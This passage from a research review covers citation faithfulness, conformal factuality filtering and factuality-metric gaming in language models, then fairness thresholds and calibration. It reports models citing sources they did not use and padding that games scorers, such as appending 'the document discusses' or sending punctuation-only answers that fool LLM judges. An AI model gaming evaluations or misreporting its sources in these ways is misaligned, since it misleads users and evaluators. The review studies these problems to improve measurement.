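The study's main version uses a retrieved passage that the model did not cite. The control rate is zero by construction, because removing the planted words restores the original input and the model, with random sampling turned off, gives its original answer. The attributable rates for the base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, were 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. RAGTruth uses general web text and the other three use Wikipedia, but the study cannot establish whether that explains the lower rate.

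In one version, the researchers planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, so the citation rate without the planted words was 100%. With them, the new answer cited the passage somewhere in 79% to 90% of the tests, a drop of 10 to 21 points. Without this control, those rates would look like evidence of widespread post-rationalization. When the researchers counted only citations on the matching sentence, planting the words raised the rate by 11 to 20 points, though only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues also counted only citations for the same statement, so citations for other statements do not inflate their 55%.

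Both studies used Natural Questions, but the rate was 57% in one and 14% in the other. The models, retrieval methods and citation rules differed, and Khan and Bhuyan counted every test. No experiment has tested these differences separately.

### Search agents trained on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same base model with RLVR. The training rewarded all three agents for correct final answers, and R-Search for steps in the search as well, but it did not reward accurate citations. The table shows attributable rates in the main version, as percentages.

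| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

No agent showed a detectable improvement over the base model. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's 3.0-point increase on RAGTruth. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about seven points, or about half the 14% base rate, so it could easily have missed a worthwhile drop from 14% to 10%.

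The test also differed from the agents' training, in which they searched several times before answering. Here each agent received five fixed passages and could not search. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, so the two models' other rates come from different sets of answers. The fixed passages make the comparison cleaner, but they exclude a document's influence on what the agent searches for next. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) measures that influence by deleting one document from a search result and replaying the rest of the run. It finds that a document's usefulness in a fixed list does not predict its effect on a multi-step search.

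Tests on a 7-billion-parameter model with fixed passages can show that citations sometimes follow copied words and that rewarding correct answers does not necessarily fix this. They do not measure how often current commercial systems cite sources they did not use, and even for this one model the rate varied fivefold between datasets.

### What a moved citation means

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may have had good reason to cite the altered passages, since the prompt told it to answer only from the passages and the altered ones did contain the planted words. In the Heath Ledger example, the cartoon summary already mentioned Batman and the Joker, so the added words brought it close to stating the answer. Khan and Bhuyan have not checked by hand how many of their cases this would explain. Some of Wallat and colleagues' cases are harder to explain this way. When they added Carl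 Weathers's name to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, Command R+ cited that passage for the fact that Weathers played Apollo Creed in the Rocky films.

A moved citation also doesn't prove that the first citation was unfaithful. Qwen may have read Ledger's name in the article both times and cited the wrong passage only the second time. The probe tests whether citations depend on matching words. If they do, even a correct citation is weak evidence that the model used the source.

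Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a similar pattern inside Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the model on the same question with a relevant and an irrelevant document, then copied parts of its internal activity from one run into the other to see which parts changed its tendency to cite. Whether the model cited a document depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document. The model's internal state at the answer was not among the strongest influences. Amplifying the parts that promoted citing restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. This suggests that the model answers and cites through partly separate processes. However, Van Dort and Heuss studied one model, mostly with single documents, and did not trace how it produced the answers.

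### Changing the fact in the source

A more direct test changes a fact in the passages given to the model and checks whether the answer changes too. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a number, usually a date, from a model's answer, replaced it with a false one everywhere in the passages, and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from memory if the model repeated the original number, and from the passages if it gave the false one.

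On the ASQA questions, the share of claims from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Among the Qwen2.5 models, it rose with size, to 13.3% at 14 billion parameters. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had citations, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

The rates depend on how far the false date is from the true one. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% with shifts of two to five years and 16.3% with shifts of 120 to 200 years. A model may read the passage carefully and still reject an absurd date, so the smaller shift is the better test. An early version of the experiment left the original dates in passage titles, which raised this model's measured rate at the default distance from 8.2% to 18.7%.

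Abbas and colleagues also tested entailment models, the usual tools for checking support, and found that they identified claims made from memory about as well as chance. The paper's explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That explanation fits ordinary passages, but in this experiment the true number no longer appeared in any passage. A good checker should have detected the contradiction, so the result mainly shows that these checkers miss changed dates. With unaltered passages, even a perfect support checker could not identify a correct citation to an unused source.

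### Removing passages

Other methods measure influence by removing parts of the context, the text that the model receives with the question. The simplest, leave-one-out, removes one passage at a time and measures how much the probability of the same response drops. This takes one run per passage.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random combinations instead. Their method usually works with sentences. Let vᵢ be 1 if sentence i stays in the context and 0 if it is removed, and let f(v) be the probability of the original response with the sentences that remain. The method computes f(v) for many random combinations and fits a linear formula:

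log(f(v) / (1 − f(v))) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Each weight wᵢ estimates how much sentence i contributed to the response. A response usually depends on only a few sentences, so the fitting method pushes most weights to zero, which reduces the number of runs needed. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

Much of the later work reduces the computation these estimates require. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out by reusing earlier computation, testing groups of sentences together and using smaller models as stand-ins. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) learns to use the model's attention to predict the effects of removing text. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs are needed to provably approximate every leave-one-out effect at once, provided the model's behavior is stable enough.

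If removing a passage makes the model much less likely to produce a statement, the passage probably contributed to it. A small effect is harder to interpret, because another passage may contain the same fact. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tests this by adding near-copies of passages, and finds that methods that remove one passage at a time fail when the context is redundant. Removing random combinations of passages helps somewhat, because it sometimes removes both copies.

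The model may also know the fact already. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared models before and after training on some of the information in the passages. For Llama 3 8B, four attribution methods ranked the passages quite differently after the training, with agreement between 0.36 and 0.43 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. They count this as a failure because a passage that supports the answer can get a low score. But if the model would now give the same answer without the passage, a low score correctly describes the passage's effect.

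Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite on claims they had already traced to memory or to the passages, and it distinguished the two no better than chance. Measuring how much the model's prediction of the disputed number changed when they removed the passages worked better, but this mostly detected what the model already knew, which is a poor guide to what it used. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the original number without any passages for 220 claims, yet it followed the altered passages on 191 of them (87%). In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), classifiers attributed 87.1% of answers to the passages when either memory or the passages alone would have been enough. Models therefore seem to use the passages most of the time, even for facts they know.

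Most of these methods need token probabilities, which hosted models often do not provide. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, compare only the final answers. They gave eleven frontier models questions along with a user's suggested answer, and told the models to name any information they had relied on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it but at most once in four tries without it. Nine of the eleven models named an influential suggestion only 1% to 31% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 55% of the time, but it also named the suggestion in 23% of the cases where it had made no difference.

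Zhou and colleagues then trained open models on the results of these removal tests. For Qwen3-8B, average accuracy across influential and non-influential suggestions rose from 49%, about chance, to 86%. Training that directly rewards accurate reporting can therefore improve how models report their sources. The main results concern users' suggestions, but the gains extended to retrieved passages.

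### Whether support or influence matters more

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, separate two meanings of attribution. A corroborative source supports a statement, while a contributive source helped cause the model to produce it. They define contribution by what the model would have written without a given training document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to passages in the prompt. Back-filling can find corroborative sources because they are "independent of the model itself", as Worledge and colleagues put it, and would support the same sentence from any other model.

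A reader checking a fact needs a source that supports it, whether or not the model used that source. For example, a drug label can confirm the dose in an answer even if the model never read the label. Worledge and colleagues list question answering and fact checking as uses for corroborative attribution. Abbas and colleagues argue that a passage lacks "confirmatory power" if it did not produce the claim. That is too strict for a reader who opens the source, because the passage's content is the same either way. Their concern is stronger when the model searched only for sources that agree with its answer, since it may have passed over one that contradicts it. But even a citation to a source the model used does not show that it considered others.

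Judging whether a model reasons from evidence requires knowing whether the sources it cites influenced its answers. Suppose a hospital gives a model its treatment guidelines, and the model answers from memory while citing them correctly. Its citations will pass every check of whether the guidelines support its answers until the hospital changes a guideline, and then the model may keep giving the old advice. Testing the model with an altered fact in the guidelines before deployment would reveal this problem, but a higher score from back-filling citations would not.

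An answer that draws on its sources can still be wrong. When Abbas and colleagues changed the iPhone's release year to 1967 in the passages, a Qwen model answered that Apple had released it on June 29, 1967, and cited those passages. Wallat and colleagues want models to meet both standards, and suggest that a model answering from memory should leave out the citation or name its memory as the source. A reader might still prefer a correct citation to none, so a product could keep the citation and label it as support found afterward.

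Researchers use these terms differently. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, 2026) uses "citation faithfulness" for whether a source supports a statement, which Wallat and colleagues call correctness. Even under Goo's definition, the share of citations judged unsupported in the same outputs ranged from about 3% to 18%, depending on how strict the checker was. A published faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret unless its developers say which property they tested and how.

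## Experiments that raise factuality scores by deleting or adding text

Checking whether a source supports a single sentence is fairly simple. For longer answers, many automatic factuality scores first have a language model split the text into short claims, each stating one fact. They then check each claim against a reference, such as Wikipedia or the retrieved passages, and report the share that pass:

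factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

FActScore, a widely used factuality score, rates short biographies. It checks each claim separately, so it can miss errors in how the claims fit together. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a misleading paragraph about Dick Hanley, a name that more than one person shares. Wikipedia supports every claim in the paragraph, so it scores 100%.

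Factual precision also does not measure how much information an answer contains. In the earlier ten-claim example, filtering raised the supported share from 70% to 86% but also deleted a supported claim. Deletion raises the share whenever the deleted claims are supported less often than the answer's claims overall, so a filter only has to be slightly better than chance at picking out unsupported claims.

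### How conformal factuality chooses what to delete

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, give a method for deciding how much to delete. They use a stricter measure than factual precision, in which an answer counts as factual only if every claim left in it is supported. A developer picks a target, such as 80% of answers, and the method finds a filter that meets it:

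1. GPT-4 answers a question, and a second prompt splits the answer into claims.
2. The software scores each claim. The most effective scoring method generated five more answers to the same question and counted how many contained the claim.
3. People label the claims in a set of calibration answers as true or false. For each answer, the software records the score of the highest-scoring false claim.
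4. The software sorts these recorded scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. Here n is the number of calibration answers, α is the share of failures the developer will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. For each new question, the software deletes the claims that score no higher than the threshold, and GPT-4 joins the rest into prose.

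Suppose there are nine calibration answers and the target is 80%, so k is (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. If the scores of the highest-scoring false claim in each answer are 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.90, the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.60.

Now a tenth question arrives from the same source. The highest-scoring false claim in its answer is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. In eight of those places it scores below the threshold, so the filter deletes it along with every other false claim. This is the whole proof in miniature, and the general result is:

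Pr(every remaining claim is supported) ≥ 1 − α

The proof requires exchangeability, meaning the new question could have swapped places with any calibration question without changing the statistics. The labels must also be correct, and GPT-4 must not add or lose claims when it joins them.

Even then, the guarantee is an average over questions. If three-quarters of the questions concern famous people and the rest concern obscure ones, a success rate of 90% on the first group and 50% on the second still averages 80%. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 labelled answers per dataset in half, the measured success rate had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

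The guarantee holds even if the claim scores are random, because deleting claims at random also makes an answer less likely to contain a false one. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being true, cutting an answer from ten claims to five raises the chance that it is entirely true from 35% to 59%. Better scores let the filter reach the same target while keeping more of the answer.

Filtering raised the share of GPT-4's biographies without a false claim from about 25% to about 80%, and kept around half of the claims. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the share of answers without a false claim rose by about 15 percentage points, and the filter removed a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, the gain was similar, but the filter removed only about a tenth of the claims. Most of the filtered biographies lost about half of their content, so the method reached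 its target mainly by shortening answers rather than emptying them.

In the published examples, readers both gain and lose from filtering. Filtering removed the birth date and a claim about award nominations from a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy but kept an accurate account of his career. In another example, GPT-4 listed four people named John Estes and said it could not tell which one the user meant. The filtered answer described only a blues musician. Everything in it was true, but a user asking about a different John Estes would no longer learn that the name was ambiguous.

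### Why an empty answer counts as a success

If the filter deletes every claim, no unsupported claim remains, so the answer counts as fully supported. The proof relies on this convention, because a high enough threshold must always be safe. Let N mean that an answer keeps at least one claim, and S that every claim it keeps is supported. Then:

Pr(S) = 1 − Pr(N) + Pr(N) Pr(S | N)

The first part, 1 − Pr(N), is the share of empty answers, all of which count as successes. The second part is the share of answers that are non-empty and fully supported. Suppose 17.23% of answers are non-empty and 90% of those are fully supported. The overall score is then 82.77% + 15.51%, or about 98%, although fewer than one question in six receives a non-empty, fully supported answer.

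Counting missing answers as correct produces higher scores than either of the denominator rules for unreadable outputs. A system that gave no answer to 95% of questions and false answers to the rest would meet a 95% target.

Researchers use the word "coverage" in conflicting ways. It can mean the share of questions that still receive a non-empty answer, which shows how often post-processing deletes an entire answer. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) instead defines it as the share of filtered answers with no false claim, so emptying an answer can raise coverage but never lower it. The paper separately reports a retention ratio, the average share of claims that remain.

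### What a 95% target costs

The 17.23% figure comes from Rehman and Yeh (2026), *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*. They filtered answers from GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B after each model had searched Wikipedia up to three times. The questions came from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and those from HotpotQA require evidence from several documents. The table shows percentages at a 95% target. The last column, calculated from their results, is the share of all questions that received a non-empty, fully supported answer.

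| Model and dataset | Fully supported before filtering | Non-empty after | Claims kept | Non-empty answers fully supported | Questions with a fully supported answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 81.40 | 36.47 | 23.57 | 95.23 | 34.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 65.33 | 17.23 | 10.72 | 89.14 | 15.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 85.33 | 51.20 | 43.16 | 95.56 | 48.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 70.87 | 38.73 | 27.06 | 93.26 | 36.1 |
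| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 64.83 | 21.00 | 11.77 | 91.47 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 66.80 | 60.17 | 39.13 | 94.56 | 56.9 |

The answers left after filtering were more reliable in every row, but there were far fewer of them. On Natural Questions, filtering reduced GPT-6 Luna's share of questions with a fully supported answer from about 65% to 15%, and its share with an answer containing an unsupported claim from about 35% to 2%. Whether filtering is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer.

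Filtering did much less harm at lower targets. With Llama on TriviaQA and an 80% target, about 67% of questions still received a fully supported answer, the same as before filtering. Filtering reduced the share of questions whose answers contained an unsupported claim from 33% to 19%, although the remaining answers were shorter.

A small increase in the target can also empty many more answers. For Llama on HotpotQA, 72% of answers were non-empty at a target of 92.5%, but only 39% at 95%. Each calibration set had 30 answers, so the 95% target gives k = ⌈31 × 0.95⌉ = 30, which sets the threshold at the highest score of any false claim in the set. A single high-scoring false claim can then empty many later answers. Rounding up also raises the effective target from 95% to 30/31, or 96.8%. A larger calibration set would reduce both effects, so these results probably overstate how much text a well-resourced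 product would have to delete at a 95% target.

Rehman and Yeh used only 60 questions per dataset and split the same outputs 100 times. Each model also judged the support for its own claims. Their claim score multiplies the similarity between the search query and a passage by the similarity between that passage and the claim. A false claim can closely resemble a passage, for example when only a date differs, so this score is a weak guide to which claims to delete.

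*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), which uses a fixed search procedure, includes a case where the factuality score rose almost entirely because answers were emptied. For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, raising the target from 80% to 95% brought the overall score to 96.43% but cut the share of non-empty answers from 64.60% to 9.70%. The share of non-empty answers that were fully supported barely changed, from 70.28% to 71.72%, so someone who received one was about as likely to find an unsupported claim in it as before.

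### Whether the filtered answer still answers the question

A non-empty answer can still be useless. Suppose a user asks where Abraham Lincoln was born, and a model answers that Lincoln, the 16th president, was born in Kentucky. If the filter deletes the birthplace, the remaining statement that Lincoln was the 16th president is true but does not answer the question.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, propose four measures that separate these failures:

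- **Non-empty rate** is the share of answers that keep at least one claim. The Lincoln answer passes.
- **Non-vacuous empirical factuality** is the share of non-empty answers in which every claim is true. The Lincoln answer passes this too.
- **Sufficient correctness** is the share of answers with enough correct information to answer the question. The Lincoln answer fails.
- **Conditional sufficient correctness** is the same share, but only among questions where the unfiltered answer had enough information. The Lincoln answer counts as a failure here, and the filter is the cause.

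The team always gave the models enough reference material to answer the question, so a failed search could not explain an empty answer. At high factuality targets, the filters kept few of the true claims under every scoring method the team used. Larger scoring models did not reliably help. Small entailment models matched or beat language models that rated their own confidence, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

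*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a factuality benchmark, counts evasive answers as inaccurate even if everything in them is true. A judge model decides whether each answer addresses the user's request, so deleting text until an answer no longer addresses the request cannot raise the score.

Chen and colleagues also tested filters on answers that differed from those used for calibration. They calibrated the filters on Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled claims, which GPT-4 had written, and applied them to smaller models' answers. The share of answers with only true claims could fall below the target, with a large drop on mathematics problems. Some entailment-based filters still met the target, but they deleted many more true claims. A company that updates its model without recalibrating the filter could lose the guarantee in the same way.

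Another test replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each answer with plausible false ones, and factuality fell sharply. Adding false claims to the calibration set as well could restore the target rate, but it left many more answers empty. Real answers probably do not deteriorate so abruptly, but the result shows that the guarantee offers little protection against kinds of error absent from the calibration data.

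Deleting single claims causes a further problem in mathematics, where each step depends on earlier ones. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) shows a solution from which the filter removed both a false final answer and a step that a later step needed. The remaining steps were all true, but a reader could not follow the argument. The paper's method maps which steps depend on which and keeps a step only if it also keeps the steps that support it. It reached 90% on a stricter measure, which requires each step to follow from what comes before, while keeping at least 80% of the claims.

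### Raising the score by adding text

Adding true claims raises factual precision, as deleting false ones does. If the answer with seven supported claims out of ten gains ten trivial but true ones, such as "She is a person", its score rises from 70% to 85% (17 out of 20). That is close to the 86% from filtering, but all three unsupported claims are still in the answer.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, changed about half of the supported claims in biographies into false ones, then appended sentences that were trivial or repeated easy facts. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher on FActScore than the clean originals.

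They also trained models to write uninformative biographies. Mistral-7B's ordinary biographies scored 54.0%, while those from the version trained this way scored 83.0%. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% with the same training. These gains came from changing the models' weights, so they are not post-processing, but they show how much a developer could raise the score by optimizing for it.

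Their remedy, CORE, selects which claims to count. It drops any claim that another selected claim already implies, and gives little or no weight to claims that would be true of almost anyone. With CORE, the ordinary Mistral biographies scored 49.6%, the uninformative Mistral ones 36.2% and the GPT-2 ones 0.68%. The score for the ordinary biographies barely changed, which suggests that CORE mostly removes padding.

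Phrases with no factual content affect some scorers' ratings. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, looked for word pairs common in the summaries that automatic metrics rated highest. From these they made the phrase "the document discusses" and appended it to other summaries. They also tried a sentence stating that the summary matches the document.

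Appending these phrases raised the scores of several entailment-based and specially trained metrics by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as human editors' corrections of real errors did. In one example, chosen because it was striking, the trained checker MiniCheck scored a claim that water has "structural memory" at 0.005 without the phrase and 0.49 with it.

The gains were often larger than the difference in scores between summaries by large models, such as GPT-4, and by much smaller ones. A developer could therefore move a weak model past a stronger one on a leaderboard by adding the same few words to every output. Copying a random sentence from the source into a faulty summary adds a true statement but leaves the error in place. This also raised most of the metrics' scores, often by as much as fixing the error did.

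### Language models as judges

Ramprasad and Wallace prompted GPT-4o-mini to rate each summary directly, and the added phrases hardly changed its ratings. But when they altered the source to contradict well-known facts, the model sometimes gave the higher rating to a summary that was true in the real world but unsupported by the source. This happened in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate. The rate is low, but it matters for grounding, which is supposed to be judged against the source.

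A judge that ignores empty phrases may still be poor at measuring how wrong an answer is. In *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues took 100 correct answers and made four versions of each with progressively more errors. They then measured how well each scorer ranked the versions, using a correlation in which −1 is perfect. Methods that split answers into claims scored between −0.94 and −0.96, while language models that judged whole answers scored between −0.70 and −0.86.

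This does not contradict the result for GPT-4o-mini, because Gharsallah and colleagues did not test added phrases, and a scorer can track real errors closely and still give higher scores to padded text. Their judges were open models from 2025 or earlier with 4 to 70 billion parameters, so stronger current judges may do better.

Empty text can also mislead language-model judges in other tasks. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, asked to check answers to questions, accepted responses that were only punctuation up to 35% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet and o1 also accepted some minimal responses. All of these judges are now old, and checking an answer is a different task from comparing a summary with its source. An evaluator who relies on a newer judge can test it by scoring the same outputs with and without a meaningless phrase.

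### When a higher score is an honest one

Filtering and padding can produce the same score but different answers. In the ten-claim example, filtering leaves six supported claims and one unsupported claim, so a person checking the answer would have fewer errors to correct. The padded answer still has the original three unsupported claims, along with seven supported claims and ten unnecessary sentences.

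Filtering is honest if the developer also reports how often the system still answers. "Answers 17% of questions, and 89% of those answers are fully supported" accurately describes GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions at the 95% target. The developer of a medical product might reasonably prefer that to a system that answers every question but whose answers are fully supported 65% of the time. "98% factual" describes the same filtered outputs, but most people would take it to mean that the system usually answers and is almost always right.

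Reporting an extra figure doesn't justify appending "the document discusses", because the phrase only raises the score. But a sentence that supplies a missing fact or a needed warning improves the answer, and a good scorer should reward it. The problem is scorers that give the same credit to text that adds nothing.

### Rewriting claims instead of deleting them

A third kind of step changes the claims themselves. RARR, which Luyu Gao and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches for evidence about a finished text and revises the parts that the evidence does not support. If an answer gives the wrong year for an event, a filter can only delete the year, but a rewriting step can replace it with the right one. The original model did not supply the correct year, so the gain comes from the whole system rather than the model alone.

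As Jiang and colleagues note, RARR's evaluation measures support for each sentence and how much of the original text is kept, counted in characters. The second measure discourages the system from replacing the answer with text copied from a source, but it doesn't measure how much the meaning has changed. For example, correcting 1887 to 1889 changes one character, and the reverse edit, which would introduce an error, scores just as well on preservation.

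## Post-processing in fairness, calibration and safety measurements

RARR and the claim filters change the wording of an answer. Other post-processing steps change only a number that goes with it, such as the model's confidence or the cut-off for a decision. Researchers developed such steps for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, before language models were widely used. These cases are easier to judge because a classifier outputs only a few numbers, and simple algebra shows how a step changes them.

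### Temperature scaling

A classifier gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the highest probability is the model's confidence in its answer. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature T, before that conversion:

probability of answer i = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

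Here zᵢ is the logit of answer i, and the sum runs over all possible answers. Suppose a question has two options, and the model gives B a logit of 2 and C a logit of 0. At a temperature of 1, its confidence in B is e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88. At a temperature of 2, the logits become 1 and 0, and confidence falls to e / (e + 1), or 0.73. The model still answers B. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes which is largest, so accuracy stays the same.

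In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues introduced temperature scaling after finding that newer networks made fewer errors than older ones but gave less accurate confidence figures. The method was the simplest and fastest of the remedies they compared, and often the most effective.

The usual measure of the problem is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

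ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|)

Suppose the model answers 1,000 questions, all with logits of 2 and 0, and gets 730 right. Its confidence in each answer is 0.88, so its ECE is |0.73 − 0.88|, or 0.15. A temperature of 2 lowers the confidence to 0.73 and the ECE to almost zero. Users benefit if they act on the confidence figure. For example, a clinic that sends every answer with confidence below 0.80 to a doctor would send all of these answers after scaling, instead of none.

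The example also shows that ECE can be low even when confidence doesn't help identify wrong answers. All 1,000 answers have the same confidence, including the 270 wrong ones. With two options per question, temperature scaling can't fix this, because it keeps the questions in the same order from most to least confident. The order can change when there are more options. A developer who reports a better ECE should therefore also report how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

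Developers normally choose the temperature that makes the correct answers in held-out data most probable. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes a variant that fits one temperature per class by minimizing ECE itself. Like ALCE's best-of-four method, this variant has the problem of selecting with the scoring metric, though choosing a handful of temperatures can inflate the score much less than choosing among whole answers.

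Temperature scaling can also make comparisons fairer. One model may have a worse ECE than another only because it is generally overconfident, which a single temperature parameter can correct. Because differences in overall confidence can hide other trends, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) compared models both before and after scaling each one.

The same division has two uses in language models, which are easy to confuse. It is post-processing in the strict sense when applied to the probabilities of A, B, C and D after the model has processed a question. Hochlehnert and colleagues' experiments with sampling temperature instead apply it before the software draws each token at random, which changes the text the model generates.

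Rescaling logits can't correct the confidence that a model expresses through its judgments in a long piece of work, because no single logit corresponds to a judgment such as how novel an idea is. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a biology exercise in which expert teams worked with Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic found the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", because it overestimated how new its minor variations on existing work were.

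### Different decision thresholds for different groups

Temperature scaling changes confidence but no decisions. Fairness researchers use a step that does change decisions. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, define a criterion called equalized odds:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Ŷ is the decision, Y is the true outcome and A is the person's group. In lending, the criterion means that people who would repay are equally likely to get a loan in both groups, and so are people who would default.

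The post-processing step keeps the model's score for each person and gives each group its own threshold. Suppose a lender uses the model to assess 200 applicants in each group, half of whom would repay, and approves everyone who scores above 0.5.

| Group and threshold | Approved, would repay | Approved, would default | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, 0.5 | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 150 of 200 |
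| Group B, 0.5 | 60 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 152 of 200 |
| Group B, 0.4 | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 150 of 200 |

Lowering group B's threshold to 0.4 satisfies equalized odds and reduces overall accuracy from 75.5% to 75.0%. The model and its scores stay the same, but 42 people get a different decision, of whom 20 would repay and 22 would default. The fairness score improves because the lender's decisions change, so the gain is real whether or not equalized odds is the right criterion.

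In real data, one threshold per group often cannot match both approval rates, because moving a threshold raises or lowers both together. The lender may then have to choose at random between two thresholds for some applicants. If the model's scores are less informative for one group, thresholds can equalize the error rates only by making decisions about the other group worse. Hardt, Price and Srebro consider this useful because it penalizes models that work well only for the majority.

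The lender also needs to know each applicant's group. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) studies the method without the usual assumption that this information is correct.

### Unprocessing

Hundreds of papers reported that altering the training data or the training algorithm worked better than changing thresholds, which many researchers had assumed was too simple to be the best method. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that two faults distorted these comparisons. The new methods often started from a different underlying model, and they usually allowed some gap in error rates to remain, while the threshold method had to remove the gap entirely.

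Suppose model A is 80% accurate with a 30-point gap in error rates between groups, and model B, trained with a fairness method, is 76% accurate with a 5-point gap. Neither is better on both measures. To unprocess B, a researcher chooses new thresholds for its scores based on accuracy alone. If B then reaches 79%, its scores are probably less informative than A's. The researcher can also choose thresholds for A that reduce its gap to 5 points. If A is still 77% accurate, it is more accurate than B at the same level of fairness.

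The gap is the largest difference between any two groups in either of the two rates. Cruz and Hardt write πᵣ(f) for the result of choosing the most accurate thresholds on model f's scores that keep the gap at or below r. Ordinary post-processing sets r to a small number. Unprocessing, written π_∞(f), sets no limit on the gap.

Their main experiments used five prediction tasks from US census data, such as income and employment, with four racial groups. They combined four standard kinds of model with five fairness methods, for 20 combinations including the standard models alone. They trained each one 50 times with different settings, giving 1,000 models per task. With other group definitions and datasets, the total was 11,000.

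For each task, they unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the most accurate one on validation data, without looking at fairness. They then post-processed that single model for every permitted gap, in steps of one percentage point, and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on test data. The post-processed model was at least as accurate as any original model at the same level of fairness.

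Some fairness methods produced more accurate models than ordinary training. Extra computing time may be one reason, since one of the better methods took about ten times as long to train as its base model. If the most accurate unprocessed model comes from a fairness method, that method contributed better scores, and a developer can still set the thresholds afterward.

Cruz and Hardt's finding agrees with a theorem from the 2016 paper that post-processing is close to optimal when the original scores are close to the best possible predictions. Other researchers have constructed cases where post-processing does badly, but these did not show up in the census data. All of the experiments used tables of personal characteristics, where current methods probably come close to the best possible predictions, so the result may not hold for text or images. It also does not settle whether anyone should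 equalize error rates.

Unprocessing, like Lyu's fixed extractor, allows a fairer comparison between models, but the two studies reached nearly opposite conclusions about post-processing. Lyu found that one post-processing step had exaggerated the gains from training, whereas Cruz and Hardt found that researchers had underrated another.

### Counting refusals

Many safety benchmarks send a model harmful requests and report the share that it refuses. The harness needs a rule for recognizing refusals, much as it needs an answer extractor on a mathematics test. The simplest rule searches for phrases such as "I can't help with". Alternatively, a person or a second language model can read each response and judge whether it provides what the user asked for.

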